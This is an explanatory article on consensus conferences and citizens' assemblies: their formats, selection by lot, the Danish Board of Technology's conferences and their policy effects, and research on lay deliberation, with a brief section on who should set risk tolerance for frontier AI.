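# Consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies on technology, and whether they could set risk tolerance for frontier AI

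## What are consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies?

Consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies are groups of ordinary people, chosen to reflect a population, mostly by lot, who study a public question, put their own questions to experts, deliberate and report what they think should happen. Political scientists class both as mini-publics. Public authorities have convened them on abortion, climate policy, city budgets, genetically modified food and, more recently, artificial intelligence. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook for organisers, reports that 733 were held between 1986 and October 2023.

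The UK held its first national consensus conference, on plant biotechnology, in November 1994. According to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*, its lay (non-expert) panel had 16 people, including a road sweeper, an airline pilot, an A-level student and a retired engineer. A geneticist can estimate how readily an inserted gene might spread to wild plants, but a doctorate in genetics gives nobody a larger say in whether higher yields justify taking that chance. Lay people will live with the consequences too, and their taxes have often helped to pay for the research.

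Most technical decisions contain value choices of this kind. Putting each of them to the whole electorate would give everyone an equal say, but few voters have time to study gene flow, and legislators have hundreds of other subjects to handle. Opinion surveys don't solve this problem, because they record what people think before they have looked into a matter. The possible approaches range from epistocracy, or rule by those who know most, to decision by everyone. A mini-public leaves the judgment to ordinary people and gives a few of them time to learn about the issue. *Forms of Mini-publics* (Escobar and Elstub, 2017) describes its purpose as finding out how the public would deal with an issue if it had the time and resources to reach an informed decision.

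The political scientist Robert Dahl outlined the idea in 1970 and developed it two decades later. He imagined perhaps a thousand randomly chosen citizens spending a year or so on a single issue, with help from scholars and staff. Real mini-publics have been far smaller and have finished much sooner.

### The main formats

Nearly all of them start with a learning phase, in which members read briefing material and hear from expert witnesses, who present evidence and answer questions but have no vote. Members then deliberate, weighing reasons and trade-offs together, usually in small groups with a trained facilitator. The final step varies more. Some panels write a joint text, some vote on proposals, and the members of a deliberative poll each fill in a questionnaire.

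The averages below come from Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, which uses 289 cases that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had collected by 2020.

| Format | Average size | Average meeting time | Selection | Role of experts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 days | Lot combined with volunteering | Answer the panel's questions in public | Joint report, by consensus |
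| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 days | Lot, balanced on traits such as age and sex | Give evidence as witnesses | Collective recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 days, over about 11 months | Random invitations, then a second lot among volunteers | Present evidence; members can ask for more | Detailed recommendations, by vote |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 days | Random sample | Answer questions between two surveys | Opinions before and after |

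The formats differ because they serve different purposes. Ned Crosby, an American doctoral student, developed the citizens' jury in 1971, modelling its manageable size on a court jury's. The Danish Board of Technology devised the consensus conference in 1987 to advise parliament on new technology, and the conference's small panel has to agree on a text. British Columbia held the first citizens' assembly in 2004 to propose a new electoral system, a choice in which politicians had an obvious interest. Assemblies have more members and far more time than the other two formats, and they often publish a minority report alongside the majority's recommendations.

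James Fishkin's deliberative poll, dating from 1988, is closer to an experiment. The organisers survey a random sample, send the participants balanced information, bring them together with experts and one another, and then survey them again. Participants don't have to reach agreement. The poll measures how their opinions changed, so it is good for comparing existing options but poor at producing new ones. It is also expensive. Escobar and Elstub put the cost at about £200,000 in 2017, compared with £30,000 to £100,000 for a consensus conference and as little as £10,000 for a jury.

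These labels are used less consistently than the table suggests. Česnulaitytė counted only six citizens' assemblies, and classed five other bodies that had used the name as juries because of their design. In Britain, weak exercises around 2000 had given the word "jury" a poor reputation, which is likely one reason later organisers preferred "assembly". People now use "citizens' assembly" for almost any panel of 40 to 200 people that meets over several days or weekends and votes on recommendations. Sources also differ on the length of a consensus conference. Escobar and Elstub give seven to eight days, probably because they include the preparatory weekends, while the OECD data give four.

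### Choosing people by lot

The claim that these bodies represent a wider public is based on selecting their members by lot, or sortition. Ideally, everyone has the same chance of a seat, so a group's expected share of the panel equals its share of the population. When the panel is small, a group's actual share can differ widely from its expected share.

Each random draw has a 90 per cent chance of missing a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population, so a panel of *n* people has a 0.9ⁿ chance of including nobody from that group. For a panel of 14, the size of Australia's 1999 consensus conference on gene technology in food, the chance is about 23 per cent. For a panel of 100, it is roughly 1 in 38,000.

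A randomly drawn panel can include members of a group without reflecting the group's share of the population. A group with 10 per cent of the population expects ten seats out of 100, but a purely random draw could easily give it anywhere from four to 16. How much this matters depends on what the panel does. One person can raise an objection that nobody else has thought of, and in a body that works by consensus that may be enough to change the report. The number of seats matters more when the panel votes. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, consider a policy that 60 per cent of the public supports. The median mini-public in the OECD's database has 40 members, and on a random panel of that size support before any discussion could easily lie anywhere between 45 and 75 per cent, so the panel might begin with a majority against the policy.

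Organisers reduce this element of chance by stratifying, which means setting quotas for traits such as age, sex, region and education and accepting only panels that meet them. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) gives the example of a panel of 100 that must have exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 people with a college degree. The 10 per cent group's proportional share of a panel of 14 is 1.4 seats, so a typical quota would require one or two members. The 23 per cent chance that the group is absent then falls to zero, as long as someone from the group has volunteered.

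Quotas guarantee representation only for the traits they list, not for combinations of those traits. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that a panel with the right number of women and the right number of young people may still have hardly any young women. Setting a quota for every combination soon becomes impossible. If an organiser uses five categories each for age, income, education and region, and two for gender, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so a panel would need at least 1,250 seats to include one person from each.

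Chance also affects deliberation. Two panels with identical make-up might reach different conclusions because of who spoke first or who was persuasive. Spada and Peixoto argue that to estimate what an informed public would conclude, organisers would have to run several independent panels on the same question and combine the results. This is feasible for a deliberative poll with a fixed questionnaire, but much harder for an assembly that writes its own proposals, since each panel would vote on a different list.

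### The people who say no

The larger problem is that most people decline to take part. Serving on a citizens' assembly is voluntary, unlike serving on a criminal jury, so organisers select members in two stages. They send invitations to randomly chosen people, often 10,000 to 20,000 of them, and then draw the panel by lot from those who say they are willing. Spada and Peixoto report that the median acceptance rate in the OECD's data is 4 per cent, and that nine in ten cases fall below 11 per cent.

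Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly held in 2020, shows how volunteers can differ from the general population. Its organisers wrote to 30,000 households, reaching an estimated 60,000 eligible people, of whom 1,715 volunteered for 110 seats. Flanigan and colleagues compared the volunteers with survey data on the general population and found that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people had volunteered at higher rates. Quotas can correct most of these imbalances. But the organisers had also asked how concerned people were about climate change, and only four volunteers were "not at all concerned". A proportional panel needed six or seven, so this group would have been underrepresented even if all four had received a seat.

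Flanigan and colleagues propose a partial remedy. If the organisers can estimate how likely each kind of person is to volunteer, they can weight the second lottery to compensate, so that a volunteer from a group where one in 100 accepts has four times the chance of a volunteer from a group where four in 100 do. In a simulation based on the climate assembly, this brought everyone's overall chance of a seat close to equal. The selection method then in use had left some people with less than half an equal chance and others with 1.3 times an equal chance. The newer software that de Azevedo and Gölz describe as widely used is designed only to make the volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow, and doesn't correct for some people being less likely to volunteer.

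A lottery cannot correct for a trait that nobody has recorded. Two retired teachers of the same age look identical on a recruitment form, even if one enjoys public meetings and the other thinks they are a waste of time. Spada and Peixoto cite research finding that people refuse for reasons such as clashing schedules, a dislike of public meetings, alienation from politics and the belief that the panel will change nothing. Clashing schedules may be harmless, but alienation probably isn't if people who distrust institutions also hold different views on the question before the panel. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues note in *Fair Enough?* that participants tend to be more engaged with politics, or with the issue under debate, than the average person.

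Better pay and a promise of real influence might bring in more people. Acceptance rates vary widely, and an assembly in Georgia reached 44 per cent. Compulsory service would not necessarily make the group representative, since American court juries still lean towards white, older and more educated people even though service is a legal duty. A mini-public is therefore best understood as a balanced group of willing citizens, much more varied than the audience at an open public meeting but not representative of the nation.

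### Estimating a risk and accepting it

A panel considering a dangerous technology faces questions about both risk estimates and risk tolerance, which are easy to confuse. A risk estimate is a judgment of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Risk tolerance is how much risk a person, company or society is willing to accept in return for benefits. Established risk management treats these as separate steps (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the hypothetical example of a company that, by releasing a model, accepts a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the model's instructions. Better testing could make that estimate more precise, but it could not show whether the risk is too high, because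 that depends on how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on safety, and how cautious to be when the estimate is uncertain. A lay panel has to rely on experts for the estimate, but it has a much stronger case for being heard on the tolerance.

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has made it urgent to ask who decides how much risk is acceptable. Much of the danger could come from a small number of decisions that private companies make about training and releasing models, while the harm could fall on people who never used the product. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, which left each company to define "intolerable" for itself. Most developers have since relied on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which extra safeguards or a halt are required.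 Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds are used as a proxy for risk without stating how much harm is likely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the developer's framework refers to an "acceptable" level of risk without defining the word. Koessler and colleagues hold that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set such limits. They also call for a discussion about how much risk society is willing to accept, and mention public consultation as one way to include citizens.

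## How did the Danish consensus conferences work, and what did they change?

The Danish Board of Technology, the public body that devised the consensus conference, organised more than 20 between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects. Parliament adopted several measures that the lay panels had asked for, though it is hard to show that the panels were the reason. Organisers in more than a dozen other countries copied the format, mostly with less effect. Denmark abolished the public Board in 2012.

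### From medical panels to lay panels

The consensus conference began as a meeting of medical experts. The US National Institutes of Health developed it in 1977 to assess treatments. Some of these treatments raised social questions to which science had no clear answer, according to the Open University's *The consensus conference concept*. The Danish Medical Research Council and the Danish Hospital Institute adopted the idea in 1983. Jorgensen, in *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark*, describes the six medical conferences they had held by early 1989.

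At these Danish meetings, specialists gave evidence and a separate panel of doctors, academics, journalists, politicians and patient representatives wrote the conclusions. The panel heard roughly 15 papers on the first day and questioned the specialists for three or four hours the next morning. It then met in private from that afternoon through the night and presented its statement on the third morning. The specialists could then point out factual errors but could not change anything else.

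The panel at the first conference, on the early detection of breast cancer, declined to recommend general mammography screening because it found no evidence of clinical benefit, although the experts present believed the opposite. Denmark still had no general screening programme when Jorgensen wrote several years later, while Sweden did. Jorgensen takes this as a sign that the conference had some influence, but adds that nobody had formally evaluated the conference programme.

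The Board of Technology went further and gave the panel's seats to people with no professional connection to the subject. Parliament had created the Board in 1986, after years of controversy over nuclear energy, biotechnology and information technology. The Board worked on technology assessment, the study of how a technology is likely to affect people, society and the environment. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, gives two reasons for giving lay people the central role. Policymakers would better understand the social side of a new technology, and the event would start an informed debate among the wider public.

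The Board was a small organisation. Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology* puts its staff in the early 2000s at about 12 and its annual grant at about 13 million kroner, then worth $1.7 million. The Board typically held only one or two consensus conferences a year, alongside workshops, hearings and expert studies.

### One conference, step by step

In September 1995 the Danish Board of Technology held a conference on gene therapy, the treatment of disease by changing genes in a patient's cells. According to the Board's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*, the aim was to get lay people's assessment of the technology, including whether Denmark should allow it. Parliament and researchers both had decisions to make about it. The panel had 11 members, and the public sessions took place in a Copenhagen theatre.

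Marris and Joly report in *Between Consensus and Citizens* (1999) that the Board generally thought it needed about 12 months to organise a conference. It looked for subjects that were topical, controversial and clearly bounded, and that required expert knowledge to discuss sensibly. A planning group then defined the topic, oversaw recruitment and the briefing material, and listed possible experts. Its members were typically academics, people experienced in running public participation and the least partial specialists available. Some groups also included representatives of interested organisations. Hendriks notes that this can let those organisations steer the preparations, but that people who help to plan a conference are also more likely to support it.

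The organisers recruited a panel by writing to randomly chosen people, about 6 per cent of whom replied. At that rate, 2,000 letters would bring in about 120 volunteers, more than enough for a panel of about a dozen with a mix of ages, backgrounds and occupations. A facilitator with no expertise in the subject chaired the panel and helped its members work together.

The panel spent two weekends preparing. Its members read about the subject, got to know one another and wrote the questions that the experts would have to answer. This gave them a good deal of control, because their questions set the agenda for the public hearing. They also chose the experts, though from the planning group's list, and many found the choice so difficult that the organisers had to help. (Experts' authority inside the process is the subject of a study by Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, of a 2003 conference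 on environmental economics.)

The conference itself lasted four days. For the first two, the experts answered the panel's questions in front of an audience that might include journalists, politicians and campaigners. Between sessions the panel withdrew to clear up misunderstandings and write follow-up questions.

At the gene therapy conference, the experts told the panel that patents could not cover medical treatments, citing Danish patent practice. This had large consequences, since patents affect who controls a therapy and what it costs. But the experts were describing one country's practice at one time, and eleven lay people with a report to write had little opportunity to find out whether other countries took a different view or whether the Danish rules might change.

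After the hearing, the panel had about 24 hours to write its report. Members tried to reach a shared understanding by discussing their reasons, which *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026) distinguishes from taking a majority vote or negotiating a compromise. The facilitators did not force them to agree. According to Hendriks, Danish practice was to see how close the panel could come to consensus, and the report could include dissenting views.

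Experts had a limited role at the end. The rule that they could correct only factual errors comes from the medical conferences. Hendriks writes that at some lay conferences they had a right of reply, after which the panel was free to revise its text. An expert could therefore persuade the panel to drop a false claim but could not delete a recommendation.

The panel presented its report to the audience and the press on the last day. The Board published the gene therapy report together with the experts' papers, so readers could compare the panel's conclusions with the evidence. Reports also went to parliament, which had no legal duty to respond. *Deliberative Impacts* (Goodin and Dryzek, 2006) describes a political expectation that parliament and the parties would reply explicitly to the recommendations. The Board then organised local debates on the subject.

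### Did the 1987 panel change Danish policy?

The Board held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, and timed it to coincide with a parliamentary debate. Levidow (2007) reports in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* that parliament then accepted one of the panel's key recommendations and excluded animals from the 1987–1990 national gene technology research programme.

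But Danish politicians were already cautious about the technology. In 1986 a "green" majority in parliament had banned the release of genetically engineered organisms into the environment. The environment minister could make exceptions only in special cases, according to The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release*. The environmental group NOAH had campaigned for legislation, and parliament later funded an information campaign and reserved some of the money for NOAH and trade unions. NOAH also organised ten public conferences of its own, on subjects including animal welfare and ethics. Members of parliament could therefore have learned without a lay panel that many people objected to the genetic engineering of animals.

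The panel's recommendation did go beyond the 1986 law, which restricted the release of organisms but did not deny funding for research on animals. Most likely, the panel gave a sympathetic majority a specific proposal when that majority could act on it. Showing a larger effect would require evidence such as an earlier draft of the programme that included animals, or members' own accounts of why they voted as they did, and Levidow offers neither.

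Goodin and Dryzek cite two more cases from the late 1980s. After consensus conferences, parliament limited genetic screening in hiring and insurance, and it banned the irradiation of all foods except dry spices. They acknowledge that nobody can prove the conferences were decisive, and that a sceptic might say the government would have adopted the same policies anyway. Heierbacher attributes a 1992 ban on requiring blood tests from job applicants partly to a consensus conference.

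In *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, Horst and Irwin (2010) found it very hard to identify recommendations that had directly entered Danish policy. They differ from Goodin and Dryzek partly over standards of proof, since Goodin and Dryzek include laws that followed a conference and matched its advice. Even by this looser standard, there are few examples for a programme of more than 20 conferences, and most come from its first years.

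Levidow gives more weight to what happened outside the conference. Between 1987 and 1990 the Board and an adult education association supported more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology, and environmental groups often sent speakers. These groups also supplied questions that parliament's environment committee put to regulators. Under this pressure, Danish officials had to consider how genetically modified crops would affect herbicide use and farming as a whole, and they urged the rest of the EU to do the same. According to Levidow, the conference contributed to this indirectly, through the wider debate. Campaigners were already so active that it is impossible to say how much of the pressure would have existed without the conference.

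The conferences influenced the criteria for judging risk more than the choice of technology. In 1999 another Danish panel, on genetically modified food, called for measures to stop monopolistic companies from controlling the products and for a way to evaluate ethical questions. These demands went beyond the scope of EU law, and Levidow argues that the authorities responded to public concern mainly by regulating physical and biological risks more strictly.

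### What politicians and the public made of them

*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) was the most detailed attempt to measure the conferences' effects. It combined a postal survey of members of the Danish parliament, in-depth interviews with members and a representative opinion poll.

Hendriks reports that the poll found 17 per cent of 1,000 people had heard of consensus conferences and could name several of their topics. That is considerable publicity for meetings with about 15 lay members each, and a Danish conference often produced more than a hundred press cuttings. But more than four in five Danes were still unaware of a procedure that was meant to stimulate national debate and had been running for about a decade.

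Hendriks draws a fairly positive conclusion from Joss's research about the conferences' influence on parliament. The Board's regular contact with members and committees enabled some conferences to trigger new legislation or an amendment. Others had little or no direct effect.

Heierbacher quotes more discouraging figures from a European study that she does not name. Three-quarters of members of parliament knew of the conferences, and about half of those had attended one. But only 13 per cent of those who knew of them, or about one in ten of all members, thought the conferences sometimes led to parliamentary discussions, debates or initiatives. Heierbacher also reports that members rarely came to meetings about the Board's findings, and that its reports often arrived either years before parliament took up an issue or a few months after it had decided.

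These findings are compatible, because a conference could influence one committee while most other members noticed nothing. Surveys of politicians are also a weak test of influence, because people forget where they first heard an idea and may credit a panel with a view they already held.

Joss concluded that participation should support, not replace, technology assessment by representative institutions. He also thought it more likely to be effective where it could connect with a strong and articulate civil society. The events of 1987 fit this view well. The panel had no power of its own, but campaigners, trade unions and adult educators were already discussing the same questions, and a majority in parliament was willing to listen. Without those groups and that majority, its report might have had no effect.

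### Britain, France and the United States

Marris and Joly list 19 consensus conferences outside Denmark by the end of 1999. Twelve dealt with genetic technologies, ten of them with uses in food and agriculture. The Board had devised the format to let lay people assess a technology while it was still being developed. But many of the foreign conferences took place after companies had begun to sell genetically modified crops, when governments faced a controversy that their usual procedures had failed to settle.

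In Levidow's account, the 1994 British conference on plant biotechnology came too early. Staff at London's Science Museum proposed it, and a public research funder, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, paid for it. The council was reluctant at first, and agreed partly because it regarded crops as "the least contentious" area of biotechnology. Civil servants objected that the subject was not on the policy agenda. Hendriks, however, includes the conference among those that had little effect because they came too late. On either account, no public authority was waiting for the panel's answer before making a decision.

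The cause was that Britain lacked an established body with regular access to parliament that could carry the panel's report further. The conference did not lack publicity. More than 400 people responded to advertisements for the panel, and the conference generated 152 news items, as many as a typical Danish one.

In France, the government itself organised the conference, in circumstances that made people doubt its purpose. France had been the only EU country to vote for a genetically modified maize in 1996. After the European Commission approved the crop, the French government allowed companies to sell it but banned its cultivation, and the chair of the expert committee that had supported it resigned the next day. In November 1997, a new left-green government lifted the cultivation ban and, in the same press release, announced a public debate on genetically modified crops that would follow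 the Danish model.

Campaign groups accused the government of asking for the public's opinion after making the decision. The accusation was only partly fair, because the government had promised not to approve any modified crop except maize until the debate was over. But Marris and Joly found that senior officials saw the conference as a convenient way out of an impasse. It gave the government a legitimate reason to delay other approvals while the European Commission and the United States were pressing for them, and it could show the Americans that French opposition was more than disguised protectionism. The organisers had about six months to prepare, half the usual time in Denmark, and held the conference in June 1998.

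American conferences had the least connection to government. The first, held in 1997 on telecommunications and the future of democracy, attracted five news items. Some of its members said they would support more conferences if the government listened and acted on the results. In 2003 Congress passed a law that required opportunities for public discussion of nanotechnology and named consensus conferences as one possible way to provide them, but the law did not oblige anybody to follow the participants' recommendations.

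Dryzek and Tucker (2008), in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. They looked at how each came about, how legitimate people considered it, and how it affected policy and public debate. They call Denmark "actively inclusive" and found that it integrated such panels into its ordinary political process. In "exclusive" France, the authorities used them as a management tool. In the "passively inclusive" United States, where groups are free to press their views but the state does little to bring them in, the panels served as a form of advocacy.

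This comparison helps to explain why copying the procedure did not reproduce its effects. The randomly sent invitations, preparatory weekends and public hearing can be much the same in Copenhagen and Paris, but a member of parliament who has worked with the organisers for years will treat the report differently from one who sees it as a government manoeuvre or another pressure group's submission. With only three countries, Dryzek and Tucker cannot separate the effect of the political system from that of other differences, such as timing. But Hendriks reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of cases. She found little evidence of substantial effects on policy outside Denmark. Politicians and officials who watched a panel often thought better of lay people afterwards but did not change their minds on the issue.

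### Should a panel try to agree?

Horst and Irwin use the word "consensusing" to mean actively seeking agreement about science and technology. They question whether public dialogue will reduce controversy, as officials commonly expect. Tony Blair, then British prime minister, spoke in 2002 of making Britain "a nation at ease with radical knowledge". Governments that hope for this may treat public doubts as an obstacle and dialogue as the way to remove it.

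One objection is that people can agree more easily when organisers leave out the hardest questions. A panel might reach consensus on how to regulate modified crops safely if nobody asks whether farming needs them. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe goes further, arguing that conflict is inherent in democratic politics and that an apparent consensus hides the views excluded from it.

Disagreement within a panel can also be useful information. At a 2001 German conference on genetic diagnostics, all 11 women on the panel opposed genetic testing of embryos before implantation, while all but one of the men supported it. Hendriks notes that this division had not appeared in the work of the expert committees or in the wider public debate. If the panel had looked for wording acceptable to everyone, its report could easily have concealed the division.

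Supporters reply that trying to agree improves the discussion. Members who want to convince everybody have to offer reasons that others can accept, whereas the leaders of a comfortable majority can stop listening and call a vote. The Danish practice of allowing dissent also answers part of the objection. It doesn't address questions that never reach the panel, although members who write their own questions can more easily raise them.

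Horst and Irwin defend the conferences on different grounds. They trace the Danish ideal to N.F.S. Grundtvig, a 19th-century priest, poet and politician who promoted "folk high schools", where ordinary people would learn through dialogue. This tradition holds that lay people have practical knowledge of how to live together, and can judge the common good better than specialists attached to a particular field. Consensus in this sense means searching together for what is good for the whole society, which can involve plenty of argument. Horst and Irwin conclude that the conferences mattered as an expression of this national ideal, and should not be judged only by the laws they influenced.

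This explains why Danes valued the conferences, but it is a weaker reason for anyone else to hold one. The ideal depends on people who already think of themselves as a community, and Horst and Irwin concede that it can look exclusionary to those from other cultural backgrounds. Counting a panel as a success because it expresses a democratic ideal also makes failure hard to recognise, since the organisers then have little reason to ask why nobody acted on its advice. Panel members, who give up two weekends and four more days to write recommendations, probably expect to do more than express an ideal.

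### From public body to Democracy x

The distrust of experts that had helped to create the lay panels later threatened the Board itself. In his New Year's speech of 2002, the new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked "arbiters of taste" and a "tyranny of experts" that stifled popular debate. Three weeks later his government published a list of expert committees to close. The Board was originally on it, although it was known around the world for giving lay people a voice.

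The Board survived with less money, and the conferences became rare. When Horst and Irwin wrote, the most recent had taken place in 2005, as part of a larger European project with outside funding. The Board then had no plans for another, but it continued to consult the public by other methods.

In June 2012 the state abolished the Board, and a new non-profit foundation took over its work. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, compiled for EPTA, a network of European technology assessment bodies, links the change to a growing divide between left and right in Danish politics. The parties talked to one another less and had less use for independent assessments, and requests for parliamentary hearings had fallen sharply over the previous five years.

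The foundation had to earn its income from outside clients and funders, such as municipalities, government agencies and the European Commission. It expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner a year, compared with the 13 million the Board had once received as a grant. It also planned rules to keep its projects independent of those who paid for them. The public Board had been able to choose a controversial subject because its governors thought the country should discuss it, but the foundation first had to find someone willing to pay for the discussion.

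The foundation has since joined with DeltagerDanmark to form Democracy x. Holm, Neuhaus and Bitsch (2025), in *De unges stemme i samtalen om generativ AI*, describe it as a commercial foundation with about 50 specialists, which has to charge for its services but makes no profit for owners. Their report describes a national dialogue on generative AI that Democracy x ran with Denmark's Data Ethics Council and a charitable foundation. It gathered the views of 361 participants, nearly all aged 16 to 25, through a digital platform in schools and colleges. Half of them asked for more knowledge about the technology and a clearer public position on its use, and one in five specifically wanted rules. The participants were not a representative sample of young Danes, and the consultation did not include a public hearing or a joint verdict, as a consensus conference's lay panel would.

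## Can lay people judge technical questions after hearing experts?

Lay people can learn the basic facts about an unfamiliar technology within a few weeks, and they often change their minds about policy after discussing it with others. There is much less evidence on whether they can tell which of two disagreeing experts is right. A panel on a dangerous technology has to learn facts, weigh conflicting testimony and form a considered judgment about values, and it can do one of these well and another badly.

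### Learning the facts

The US National Citizens' Technology Forum, held in March 2008, was a modified consensus conference on human enhancement, the use of technologies such as brain implants to extend people's abilities. Its organisers chose 89 people from more than 350 applicants in six cities and offered each $500. Participants received a 61-page briefing and met in their own cities for a weekend. They then questioned experts and talked to the other groups in nine two-hour online sessions. Finally, each city's group met again to write a consensus report.

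Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, compared participants' survey answers from before and after the forum. On average, they answered 3.97 out of six factual questions correctly beforehand and 5.27 afterward. Lucky guesses can inflate this score, so Cobb also devised a scale from −6 to +12 that gave no credit for guesses, subtracted a point for confident mistakes and added an extra point for very confident correct answers. The average on that scale rose from 3.72 to 8.96.

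The forum had no control group, and only 73 people completed both surveys. These problems matter less for a test of knowledge than for a test of opinion, because few people would have learned what a "transhumanist" is outside the forum. A more serious weakness is that the quiz was mostly definitions, so a participant could get full marks without knowing whether a particular implant was safe.

Opinions also changed. Support for implants that would send information directly between people's brains fell from 31 to 11 per cent, while support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89 per cent. But Cobb found that people's knowledge scores did not explain their opinions or how those opinions changed. His preferred explanation is that the facts in the quiz had no logical bearing on the policy questions. If so, the forum shows that people learned and reconsidered, but not that the learning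 caused them to reconsider.

### Weighing experts who disagree

To test lay people's judgment properly, a researcher would need questions that divide experts but have answers the researcher already knows, and such questions are rare. Cobb points out that calling a group's decision "better" requires an independent, objective standard, which researchers normally lack. The available evidence is therefore indirect.

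*Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to the well-reasoned arguments people took up, which suggests that they do more than follow the most forceful speaker. But a well-reasoned argument can start from a false premise, and the Danish gene therapy panel could not have worked out by careful reasoning whether the patent rules its experts described applied abroad.

Lay people can still do some useful checking. They can ask each expert to answer a rival's main objection, find out who pays for the research, and separate disagreements about evidence from disagreements about what is acceptable. This only works if the rival is in the room, so it matters a good deal who chooses the experts. Organisers can also provide neutral fact checkers. At America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in the United States in 2019, participants could send them questions and get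 replies during the event. Fact checkers can help when the answer is already established, but they can't settle a question on which the whole field is divided.

### Forming a considered judgment

America in One Room provides some of the strongest evidence on how deliberation changes opinions about policy, because it had a large random sample and a control group. Over a long weekend in Dallas, 526 registered voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). They met in moderated groups of about 13, read briefings that gave the case for and against each proposal, and questioned experts with opposing views. A control group of 844 people answered the same surveys without the briefings or discussions.

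Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. On 26 of them, Democrats and Republicans started on opposite sides, with at least 15 per cent of each party at opposite ends of the scale. The parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of the 26, and converged significantly relative to the control group on 20, including a trade agreement that both parties ended up supporting. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government-funded savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Each party's ratings of its warmth towards the other rose by 13 or 14 points, while the control group's hardly changed.

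The control group makes it unlikely that national news caused these shifts. It does not show which part of the weekend mattered, although Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls in which people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Opinion on immigration moved in a liberal direction, but a simple left-wing bias in how the organisers ran the event would not explain why Democrats retreated from several expensive progressive proposals.

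Some of the effects faded, but *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that participants' voting intentions and actual voting still differed from the control group's about a year later.

This shows that committed partisans will reconsider their positions when they hear the other side's reasons, which is a large part of what people mean by considered judgment. It doesn't prove that the new opinions were better, because two parties can converge on a mistake. The result is most relevant to questions that evidence alone can't settle. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizens' jury in which about 20 Brussels residents discussed how a hypothetical AI system should ration electricity during a shortage. Pop Stefanija and Heyman say that juries suit issues like this one, with trade-offs and no clear right answer, but they also found that the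 format narrowed the problem the jurors could discuss.

### Do groups make people more extreme?

The main worry about group discussion is group polarisation, in which a group's members move further in the direction they were already leaning. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 people in Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from mostly liberal Boulder and others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

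In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), even the opinions that participants gave anonymously became more extreme and more alike, so public conformity does not explain the whole effect. One likely cause is that members of a like-minded group hear many arguments for their own side and few against it. Another is that people compare themselves with others in the group and adjust their views to fit in.

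Defenders of mini-publics reply that a proper panel has mixed groups, trained moderators and balanced briefings. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) tested whether discussion polarises people under these conditions, using 21 deliberative polls with more than 5,000 participants. Counting each small group's opinions on each issue as one case gave 2,601 cases. If discussion usually polarised people, the group's average opinion should have moved towards the nearer extreme in far more than half of them. It did so in 45 per cent, and the average movement was about two points towards the middle on a 100-point scale. Individual opinions still moved by about 20 points on average.

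Luskin and colleagues also checked whether groups drifted towards the initial views of their male, better-educated or richer members. Groups did so slightly less than half the time for each of the three categories. Opinions within a group became more alike in about 60 per cent of cases, but only slightly.

This is strong evidence about deliberative polls, although their inventor, James Fishkin, co-wrote the paper. It is weaker evidence about consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies. As Luskin and colleagues acknowledge, asking a group for consensus puts pressure on people to conform, and a show of hands may have a similar effect. Deliberative polls use confidential questionnaires instead.

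The Technology Forum, which did seek consensus, was a small test of whether deliberation polarises groups. On whether the benefits of enhancement outweighed the risks, only one of the six groups moved further in the direction it had started in, and opinions became more varied in five. On how hopeful people felt, four groups moved slightly in the direction polarisation would predict. But some groups had only seven people answering these questions, so only a very large shift would have been clear. Cobb adds that most participants knew little about the subject beforehand, and that a more contentious subject might have produced different results.

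Mixing people with different views may not be the only safeguard against polarization. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015), in *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?*, randomly assigned Finns to like-minded or mixed groups to discuss immigration under deliberative rules. Participants with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even in the like-minded groups, and people learned about as much in both types of group. *Deliberation and Polarization* reports that deliberation also moderated decisions in a laboratory experiment in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a refugee organisation.

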